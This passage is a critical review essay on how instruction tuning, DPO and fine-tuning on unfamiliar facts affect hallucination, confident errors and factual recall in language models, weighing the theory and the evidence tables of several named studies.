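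Huang and colleagues use a theorem to argue that when a fact is missing from the reference model, DPO drives the model towards complete certainty in whatever answer it ranks first. DPO does push the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers further apart, although this holds equally for facts the model knows. The claim that this wider gap makes the model certain is much weaker. If both answers start at a probability of 1%, and the preferred one falls to 0.5% while the rejected one falls to 0.001%, the gap grows and the DPO loss falls even though the preferred answer has become less likely. And if the preferred answer is "I don't know", the same loss favours abstaining. The proof also covers only pairs in the training data, so it applies to other questions only if the effect generalises to them.

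Their experiments give the argument partial support. They took a tuned version of Mistral-7B, trained it further with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs, and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. There were 1,615 before this training, 1,630 after one pass through the data, 2,409 after eight passes and 2,137 after ten. When they capped the gap, the count after eight passes was only 1,559, which is decent evidence that the growing gap contributes to confident errors. But one pass barely changed the count, and Huang and colleagues describe the ten-pass run as a stress test. Another model, Qwen3-8B, showed no runaway growth in its preference for its top answer.

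Higher confidence also doesn't by itself produce more false statements, because a model that always gives its most likely answer will give the same answer at 60% confidence as at 99%. Overconfidence does harm when the model or its user relies on that confidence to decide whether to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, a model that is 90% confident but right only half the time will answer and lose an average of one point per question.

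### Why tuning should reduce errors

Tuning could correct some faults of base models, such as repeating popular falsehoods from their training text. Preference training should help most with these falsehoods because raters can recognise many of them. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Language models would make unsupported statements even if their training text contained no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch. Some true statements of this kind will be missing from the training data. Their share of future text is close to the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once, according to the Good-Turing estimate. A model that predicts text well must give unseen statements about this much probability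 in total. The training data doesn't indicate which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false (each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones), so most of that probability goes to false statements.

In its simplest form, their result is that with a probability of at least 99% over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where M is the fraction of facts seen once, F/H is the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations, and n is the number of training documents. Suppose M is 20%, there are a million documents and a million possible hallucinations for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at least 19% of the time when it produces statements of this kind.

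Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it generates statements about as often as they occur in natural text, at least on average across statements it considers equally likely. More commonly, "calibrated" means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that says "I don't know" far more often than people do on the web is miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, even if its confidence is perfectly accurate. Their claim that tuning may reduce hallucination but worsen calibration therefore doesn't imply that tuning makes models overconfident.

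If tuning raises miscalibration to 15 percentage points in the example, the minimum error rate falls from 19% to about 4%. The actual error rate may not fall, because a lower minimum only makes improvement possible. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define *innovation* as the probability that a model puts on statements outside its training data. They prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. So in this setting, miscalibration alone doesn't help, and tuning has to move probability away from unseen claims, for instance towards abstaining.

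Pretraining gives a model little reason to abstain because, as Kalai and Vempala note, writers rarely stop mid-sentence to say they have no idea. A few solved examples in the prompt might get a base model to abstain occasionally, but tuning can reward abstention directly and, in principle, teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Such a system would also be nearly useless for most requests, so a fall in errors is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model attempts an answer.

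The theorem also has a narrow scope. It assumes that all unseen facts are, on average, equally likely to be true and that the model has no prompt, though the later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to prompts. It gives no statistical reason to expect errors in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times in training. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document in front of it, so details that a base model invents in a summary must have another cause.

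### Does creativity have to cost accuracy?

Mohsin and colleagues claim that creativity and factuality are fundamentally at odds. Their paper contains several theorems about hallucination, but the trade-off isn't one of them. It comes from the equation

A + αC = κ,

where A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is a positive weight and κ stands for the model's total capacity. If the sum is constant, more creativity obviously means less accuracy. But they posit that the sum is constant, and give no proof. An upper limit, A + αC ≤ κ, would be easier to defend, and a model below the limit could improve on both. The equation also treats creativity and accuracy as single quantities, whereas a model can invent freely when someone asks for a story and stick to what it knows when someone asks for a date.

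The theorems themselves concern unavoidable error. One takes any list of models that a program could enumerate and constructs a set of "true" answers designed to disagree with each model somewhere. Another shows that any model which must answer yes or no will make infinitely many mistakes about whether computer programs eventually stop. Neither mentions creativity or tuning, or estimates how often errors would occur in ordinary use. The result about stopping also leaves no room for "I don't know", so it doesn't conflict with the database example. (A further theorem, that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, has a faulty proof as printed: it picks models using k mod (k + 1), which is always just k. A different ordering of the models would repair it.)

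Sampling involves a trade-off between variety and accuracy. The model divides the scores of all possible next tokens by a setting called *temperature* (T) before converting them to probabilities. If the right token has a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10% at T = 1, the wrong token's probability rises to 25% at T = 2 and falls to about 1% at T = 0.5. Higher temperatures give more varied stories and, in cases like this, more errors. But this trade-off holds for a fixed model with one setting for every task. Users can choose a different temperature for each task, and the formula doesn't show how training on creative writing changes the scores.

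Das and Srivastava's result on innovation is the nearest thing to a theorem about novelty. It assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that true statements are rare. If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, each has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so on average at least 99.9% of the probability a model assigns to unseen statements goes to false ones. The conclusion follows easily from these assumptions, but the first is reasonable for birthdays and not for anything a model can work out, such as a new sum. The framework also makes no allowance for fiction, so an original line in a poem would count as a hallucination because it lies outside the set of documents that defines truth.

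Kalai and colleagues also cite related work proving that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones. But a model can write an original story without being able to produce every valid sentence, so whether training for creative writing makes a model invent more in factual answers remains an empirical question.

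### Size and net direction

The theorems above don't predict whether tuning raises or lowers the number of unsupported statements, or by how much. For example, suppose a model can't answer 40 of 100 questions, and its base version guesses at 30 of them. Tuning that rewards abstention might cut the guesses to 10, while tuning that grades answers only as right or wrong might raise them to 38.

Whether tuning increases or reduces unsupported statements depends on how often judges catch false claims, how the reward treats abstention, and how far habits learned on the training questions spread to other questions. These factors differ between training recipes and can't be derived from the theory. The measured effect also depends on the mix of test questions. Tuning could plausibly correct popular myths while encouraging guesses about obscure dates, and unsupported statements would then fall on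 a test made up mostly of myths but rise on one made up mostly of dates.

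## Comparisons of released base and tuned models

The most direct way to see what tuning changes is to ask a base model and its tuned version the same questions. Researchers have done this since 2022, and their conclusions conflict. Much of the conflict comes from the tasks they chose.

### OpenAI's early results

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with its base model, GPT-3, on requests where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT made things up about half as often. But a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning made things up even less often, so reinforcement learning seems to have undone part of the improvement. These tests measured faithfulness to the supplied text, so they don't show whether the model knew more or less about the world.

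OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was much worse after tuning. This loss of calibration doesn't by itself mean that the tuned model makes more false statements.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) separated wrong answers from avoided questions in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided a question or gave an irrelevant reply. Later models did this much less and more often gave plausible wrong answers. The attempt rate therefore rose, but the later models were often both larger and more heavily tuned, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to tuning.

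### Surveys with opposite conclusions

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 open models on 15 tasks and averaged the results into a faithfulness score and a factuality score. The models included seven tuned versions of four base models. The table shows how many points each tuned version gained or lost relative to its base model.

| Base model | Tuned version | Faithfulness | Factuality |
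|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-13B-Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes-2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B-Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that tuning improves faithfulness, that factuality improves little or declines, and that the two may trade off. Their results support these conclusions only weakly. Faithfulness rose in five of the seven cases and factuality in four. OpenHermes and Zephyr share a base model, but OpenHermes improved on both scores and Zephyr got worse on both.

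The faithfulness score also measures things other than unsupported statements. One component, IFEval, checks whether a model follows detailed instructions, which it can fail to do without inventing anything. The summarisation component measures word overlap with a reference summary, which may itself include claims that aren't in the article. Other components test for unsupported statements more directly. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage with a random name and checks whether the model answers from the passage or from memory, and SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Hong and colleagues trace the gain in faithfulness mainly to instruction following and summarisation, so it could have come largely from doing the task properly. The loss in factuality came from tasks that involve answering questions from memory and judging whether statements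 are true.

Kulkarni and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about tuning. They had models answer questions from TruthfulQA and continue conversations from FaithDial, a dataset in which each reply should rest on supplied knowledge. They compared base models with their tuned versions on nine automatic measures, using paired significance tests. All nine showed a significant difference on TruthfulQA and seven did on FaithDial, including the GPT-4 judge that agreed best with human labels. They interpret these differences as a reduction in hallucination.

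A significant p-value indicates that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but even a tiny difference can be significant if there are enough comparisons. The result is somewhat more convincing because the judge was instructed to count an answer as a hallucination if it went beyond the reference answers, even when it was consistent with them. Tuned models tend to write more, so this rule should have worked against them. But the judge also gave good marks to Gemma's frequent refusals, so some of the improvement may come from answering fewer questions.

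In medicine, *Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) reports the opposite, that instruction tuning and RLHF made models worse at controlling hallucination, slightly for Falcon and OpenAI's models and more clearly for Llama. Pal and colleagues built tests from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States, with 18,866 items for each of three reasoning tasks. In the first, the model judges whether a randomly suggested answer to a multiple-choice question is right. In the second, "none of the above" replaces the correct option. The third presents fake or nonsensical questions, which the model should recognise. In separate memory tests, the model has to provide things like the title of a medical article from its identification number.

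This is the weakest of the three surveys as evidence about tuning. The two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, were both already tuned, so they don't form a base and tuned pair. Falcon's accuracy on the fake questions barely changed, from 99.89% for the base version to 99.35% for the tuned one. Because every question in that test is fake, a model that rejected everything would get full marks. The published scores go as high as 188, but no score should exceed 1, because the scoring rule averages 1 point for each right answer and -0.25 for each wrong one. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up test, GPT-3.5 got only 7% right without solved examples and improved considerably with a few. A base model and a chat model could easily react differently to the same prompt.

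Task type explains much of the disagreement. Tuning should help on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular myths that raters can often recognise, and on FaithDial, which supplies the facts, so a model mainly has to use them. There is less reason to expect tuning to help a model recall an obscure fact or an article's title, because raters can't easily check the answer and the prompt doesn't supply it. Hong and colleagues' factuality score averages results across both kinds of question, including TruthfulQA and PopQA, which asks mostly about obscure people and things, so the score could rise or fall depending on the mix. But task type can't explain why three tuned versions of Mistral-7B moved in different directions on identical tasks, which must be due to how developers tuned them.

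### Confident errors in five model pairs

The largest recent comparison on questions about obscure facts is *The Alignment Paradox*, from September 2026. Huang and colleagues gave five base models and their tuned versions 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a collection by trivia enthusiasts. They concentrated on confident errors (wrong answers with a mean probability of 95% or more). One example is the tuned Qwen3-8B, which named Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* with a mean probability of 99.5%. (John le Carré wrote it.)

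The last column below follows from their counts of right and wrong answers above the 95% threshold.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
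| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors increased by a factor of 10 to 35. These ratios are so large partly because the base models made such errors on at most 0.5% of the questions. Even after tuning, the share was 2.5% to 9.3%. The total number of wrong answers rose by 14% to 24%, or about 1,700 to 2,350 per model. This increase was roughly as large as the increase in confident errors, or larger. The counts therefore don't show how many of the new confident errors were on questions that the base model had answered correctly, rather than wrongly but with less confidence.

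The last column shows that the problem is more than a general rise in confidence. The tuned models also gave many more confident answers that were right, but only the base models met the standard that answers above the threshold should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

Software that uses these probabilities to decide when to abstain can't easily check a tuned model's most confident answers by asking again, because confident errors often recur. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers, at a temperature of 0.7, to questions that had produced a confident error, the same error came back 68% of the time for Mistral-7B and 72% for Qwen3-8B.

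### Refusals and inconsistent counts

Huang and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it contained the right name or a known alias. The main scoring has no category for abstention, so "I don't know" apparently counted as a wrong answer. Abstentions probably added little to the count of confident errors, since two annotators checked 500 of these errors and judged 493 to be plainly false statements. Huang and colleagues also prompted the models for "only the entity name", which discourages refusals. But nobody audited the less confident wrong answers, so refusals could account for some of the fall in accuracy.

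The same prompt may have caused some of the errors by not giving the model the option to abstain. In a later test, Huang and colleagues told four tuned models to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Half of the original answers in the test sample were confident errors and half were confident and correct. Qwen3-8B dropped 75% of its confident errors, nearly always by abstaining or hedging, but it also lost 35% of its correct answers. Mistral-7B dropped only 8% of its errors and Llama-3.1-8B only 5%. So one line in the prompt can greatly change how often a tuned model attempts an answer, but it doesn't for every model.

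A more serious problem is that the results are inconsistent. An appendix breaks the figures down by dataset, for what should be the same models and questions. But adding up its counts and averaging its accuracy figures, weighted by the number of questions, gives quite different overall results.

| Model | Confident errors, main results | Confident errors, appendix | Accuracy, main results | Accuracy, appendix |
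|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 63 → 1,630 | 52% → 42% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 92 → 924 | 46% → 38% | 41% → 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 23 → 672 | 55% → 46% | 39% → 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 113 → 1,130 | 51% → 43% | 47% → 57% |

Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points in the main results but rises by about 10 to 12 points in the appendix. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Different prompts could be responsible, since the models' answers depend so much on them, but this is a guess. The paper therefore doesn't show whether tuning made these models wrong more often. The evidence for a rise in confident errors is stronger because the rise appears in both sets of figures, with ratios between 10 and 29 in the appendix for the four models in the table.

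### Three prompts and four stages

Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the tuned weights from that of the chat format. They gave the base model a prompt with solved examples, and the tuned model either a chat prompt or one without chat markers. The confident-error counts match the appendix rather than the main results.

| Model | Base, solved examples | Tuned, bare prompt | Tuned, chat prompt |
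|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the weights probably do matter. But removing the chat format left only 51% of the increase in the number of confident errors for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. Most of the additional errors in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B therefore appeared only with the chat format.

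The bare prompt also differs from the base model's prompt, although the paper calls them identical. The base model received an instruction to answer concisely and two solved examples, one about the author of *1984* and one about the capital of France. The tuned model received only the question and "A:". A clean test would have given both models both prompts. The difference between the first two columns mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the examples, and it isn't obvious whether the examples raised or lowered the count.

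Comparing checkpoints from successive stages of the same recipe is more informative. Tülu 3 starts from Llama-3.1-8B and has a released checkpoint for each stage of tuning.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident correct answers (share of questions) | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
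| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Every stage added confident errors. DPO added the most, which fits the argument that its loss keeps widening the gap between answers, but supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled the count. The increase in the last stage suggests that rewarding correct answers on some tasks didn't make the model more cautious about trivia. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length can't explain the trend. Huang and colleagues don't report overall accuracy by stage, so the total number of wrong answers may have risen or fallen.

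Their other sequence shows how much answer length can distort this measure. Mistral-7B made 186 confident errors as a base model, 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO, which produced Zephyr. The count fell to 13 because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official", which have many possible alternatives, pulled the average probability below 95%. With a threshold of 80%, the fine-tuned version made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. Zephyr's answers were longer still, at 29 to 41 tokens on average. Its 655 errors are hard to compare with the base model's 186, because in a long sentence the average is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the name itself.

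### A cap on preference training

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose a version of DPO that stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers at some point. In the loss function, they replace βΔ with the smaller of βΔ and a cap:

cap = M₀ · e^(−γH / ln V).

H is the entropy of the reference model's first token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. M₀ and γ are constants. Once βΔ exceeds the cap, the loss stops changing, so the pair no longer influences training. With M₀ = 3.8 and β = 0.1, this happens at a gap of 38 if H is 0, and at a smaller gap if H is higher.

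The variable cap is meant to reduce training on questions where the model is unsure, but with these settings uncertainty barely changes the cap. The tuned Mistral-7B had an average first-token entropy of about 0.9 on the test questions, which lowers the cap only from 3.8 to 3.5 (with γ = 1). In a trial on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO left 153 confident errors, a fixed cap left 142, and the best variable cap left 138. The difference of four errors between the two caps is weak support for the more complicated variable cap.

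After one pass through the preference data, the cap reduced confident errors from 1,630 to 1,591 (2.4%). After eight passes, the reduction was 35%, mostly because ordinary DPO got worse. Ordinary DPO's accuracy also fell to 43.8%, while the capped version's stayed at 47.6%. So the cap is useful protection against training for too long. For a single pass, doubling β to 0.2 is a simpler alternative. It left ordinary DPO with 1,595 confident errors, practically the same as the 1,593 with the cap.

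The cap also doesn't reverse the earlier effects of tuning. These experiments started from a tuned Mistral-7B that already made 1,615 confident errors, compared with 63 for the base model in the appendix. Nobody has yet shown what would happen if developers used the cap throughout tuning, and the cap would not address errors that supervised fine-tuning introduces.

### Facts that tuned models stop producing

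Tuning may also make a model worse at recalling facts it could produce before. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, noticed this while competing in LM-KBC 2026, a contest in which open models have to supply facts from memory. For a quick comparison, they asked each model for the areas of 100 places and objects such as lakes. They tried several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers for each, and took the most frequent answer. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

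The base model was given an unfinished sentence to complete, and the tuned model was tested both this way and through its chat format. The tests also recorded how often at least one sample contained the correct answer.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat | Correct at least once, base → tuned chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
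| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

Unlike the three-prompt test, this comparison gives the base and tuned models the same kind of prompt. The tuned models do about as badly with it as in their own chat format, so the chat format can't explain the 30-point gap for Gemma-3-27B. With only 100 questions, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps of 5 to 8 points for Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Nemo could easily be. Khalil and Mourad also chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions they scored, which makes all the figures a little too high and favours models whose results vary more between wordings.

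They infer that the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot facts because the correct answer often failed to appear in any sample, which is plausible but not established. Huang and colleagues found that tuning concentrated probability on fewer first tokens in the models they tracked by stage. If the same happened to Gemma 3, the correct answer could still have some probability and not appear in a dozen samples. Sampling hundreds of answers, or measuring the correct answer's probability directly, would help show whether a model lost the fact or only became less likely to state it, though the difference matters little to a user who gets one answer.

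Areas are also an unusual kind of fact. The full contest had 475 test items on six relations, including stadium capacities, countries' neighbours and places of death. On nearly 20% of the items, the right response was to give no answer. Khalil and Mourad ran the same system on each base and tuned pair, changing only the weights and refitting the voting thresholds where needed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base model's advantage was 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models, 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.000 for Gemma-2-27B. The loss in Gemma 3 therefore holds across a broader set of facts, but it is much smaller than the result for areas suggests.

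The headline figure, a difference of 0.116 for Gemma-3-27B, compares the base model with a separate chat system that used different prompts and a different way of selecting answers. The difference was 0.203 for areas but only 0.012 for countries' neighbours. This fits the idea that tuning most harms recall of precise facts a model knows weakly, since most models know which countries border France. But the contest score also counts giving no answer as correct when none exists, so it doesn't measure recall alone.

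### Same base, different recipes

A base model and the tuned model built from it share the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from what the developers did afterwards or from how the researchers prompted them. The comparison alone doesn't show which of these caused the difference. The demand for helpful answers is one possible cause, but the demonstrations, the preference data, the reward, the number of training passes and the amount of safety training could also contribute, and developers rarely publish all of these details.

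Comparisons of several tuning recipes give some idea of how much these choices matter. Hong and colleagues' three tuned versions of Mistral-7B ranged from a loss of 4.7 points in factuality to a gain of 2.0. Google tuned both Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-27B, but only the newer model lost much in Khalil and Mourad's tests. Gemma 3 also had different pretraining, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the tuning recipe, but it does count against the view that instruction tuning always causes the same loss of knowledge.

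The Tülu 3 checkpoints narrow the cause down to a training stage, but each stage introduced both new data and a new objective. The extra confident errors after DPO could come from its loss function or from the kind of answers its judges preferred. The companies behind the leading assistants seldom release their base models, which also limits the comparisons researchers can make. Most of the pairs here have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and larger models, which know more obscure facts, might respond differently to tuning. To find out whether a particular ingredient causes unsupported statements, researchers have to train copies of one model that differ only in that ingredient.

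## Fine-tuning experiments with facts the model does not know

Schulman argued that demonstrations containing unfamiliar facts teach a model to make things up. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning copies of one base model on equally many questions and varying only how many of the answers it already knows. The best-known experiment of this kind is by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

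### Sorting facts by what the model knows

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and wrote questions from the public database Wikidata, such as where a town is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four categories.

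| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with all ten sets | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right with some sets | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
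| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The sorting isn't perfect, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that failed to match and found that 10 differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail.

The researchers built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the same mix of topics but different shares of facts the model did not know. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set for up to 50 passes through the data. The roughly 10,500 test questions concerned other people and places, so the training could not have taught the model their answers. If one copy scores lower than another, it is mostly because it fails to give answers the base model could give.

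### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. When training stopped at that point, the test score was almost the same with or without the unknown facts in the training set. After 50 passes the model had memorised the whole training set, and copies trained on a larger share of unknown facts did much worse.

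The table shows test accuracy for copies each trained on one type of question, and for a copy trained on the natural mix in the database.

| Training questions | All test questions, peak → 50 passes | Highly known test questions, peak → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |
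| Natural mix | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |

A model that memorised only unknown facts got 44% of the highly known test questions wrong, although the base model had answered all of them correctly with every prompt. That training set was extreme. With the natural mix, where about a third of the facts were unknown, accuracy on the same questions fell by only 2.5 points, even after 50 passes. Fine-tuning can also make existing knowledge easier to recall. The best training set consisted of facts the model only sometimes produced, and it raised accuracy on "maybe known" test questions to 70%, compared with 60% after training on highly known facts.

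Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. The equation fits well (R² = 0.86). For a training set that is half unknown, it predicts 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned all the facts of both kinds. The predicted fall of 4.2 points matches the measured one, from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

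The linear relation holds for unknown facts that the model has learned, which is why stopping early helps. U also rises with the number of passes, so the regression alone may not separate the effect of new facts from the effect of long training. But copies of the model trained without the unknown facts lost little accuracy over 50 passes, so the new facts are the likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

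The harm also spread to questions about seven relations that did not appear in the training data, such as who founded or owns something. For these the coefficient on U was −3.0, so learning the locations of obscure places made the model somewhat worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned more generally to give answers it has no basis for.

### Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know"

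That interpretation needs care. The models answered every question throughout these tests, so the extra errors can't be cases where a model used to abstain and now guesses.

In a further experiment, Gekhman and colleagues gave the model a way to abstain. They took the training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". Their results, converted to counts per 100 test questions, are below.

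| Training data | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers, peak | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Factual answers, 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, peak | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

At the peak, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers but also 7 right ones. The answers the model still gave stayed 61.8% accurate through 50 passes. Training on the same questions can therefore make a model less reliable or much more cautious, depending on the answers paired with them.

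### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for why the labels on unanswerable training questions have so much influence. When a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess", the one distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training questions. The researchers predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

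An experiment with Llama 2 7B tested whether a model's answers to unfamiliar questions follow the pattern of answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The model was tuned on multiple-choice exam questions in two versions. In one training set, the correct letters for the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

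An experiment with trivia questions tested whether it matters which training questions are labeled "I don't know", or only how many. One model was trained only on true answers, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it said so more often as questions became less familiar. A third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and it used the phrase about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The labels therefore have to be on questions that the particular model can't answer.

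The same was true of reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earns −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

A reward model for long answers has to assess whether the claims are true, and these can include claims about unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model, built on Llama 2, on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5. These contain many true claims that Llama 2 can't verify, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained another on Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims are mostly false, and it learned to give such claims low scores.

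| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The last version made far fewer false claims than the others with no loss of true ones, so it didn't improve simply by writing less. Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to caution about unfamiliar claims. Another possible reason is that the better reward model had trained on text more like the text it later scored.

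These experiments mostly concern questions that the model couldn't have answered correctly anyway, and fine-tuning determines what it says instead of a correct answer. The loss of well-known facts that Gekhman and colleagues measured is a different problem and needs a separate explanation.

### Guessing or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues give two possible causes for these losses. The tuned model may still hold the fact but give a made-up answer, or it may have forgotten the fact. They counted both as hallucinations and did not determine which was responsible. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cause is forgetting.

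They first reproduced the effect in a smaller and cleaner setting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. A control copy trained only on known facts stayed at 96%, which shows that the unknown facts caused the loss, rather than fine-tuning itself. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B fell to about 85%, compared with 95% to 97% for their controls.

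However, the control did reduce accuracy on weakly known facts. Accuracy on these fell from about 15–17% to 4–5% after training on highly known facts alone, but stayed near 14% when the training set included unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make less accessible ones harder to retrieve.

The main experiment used invented places. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a country at random, and the model learned to name that country. They varied the number of invented places from a thousand to a million and measured how much worse the model became at naming the countries of real places.

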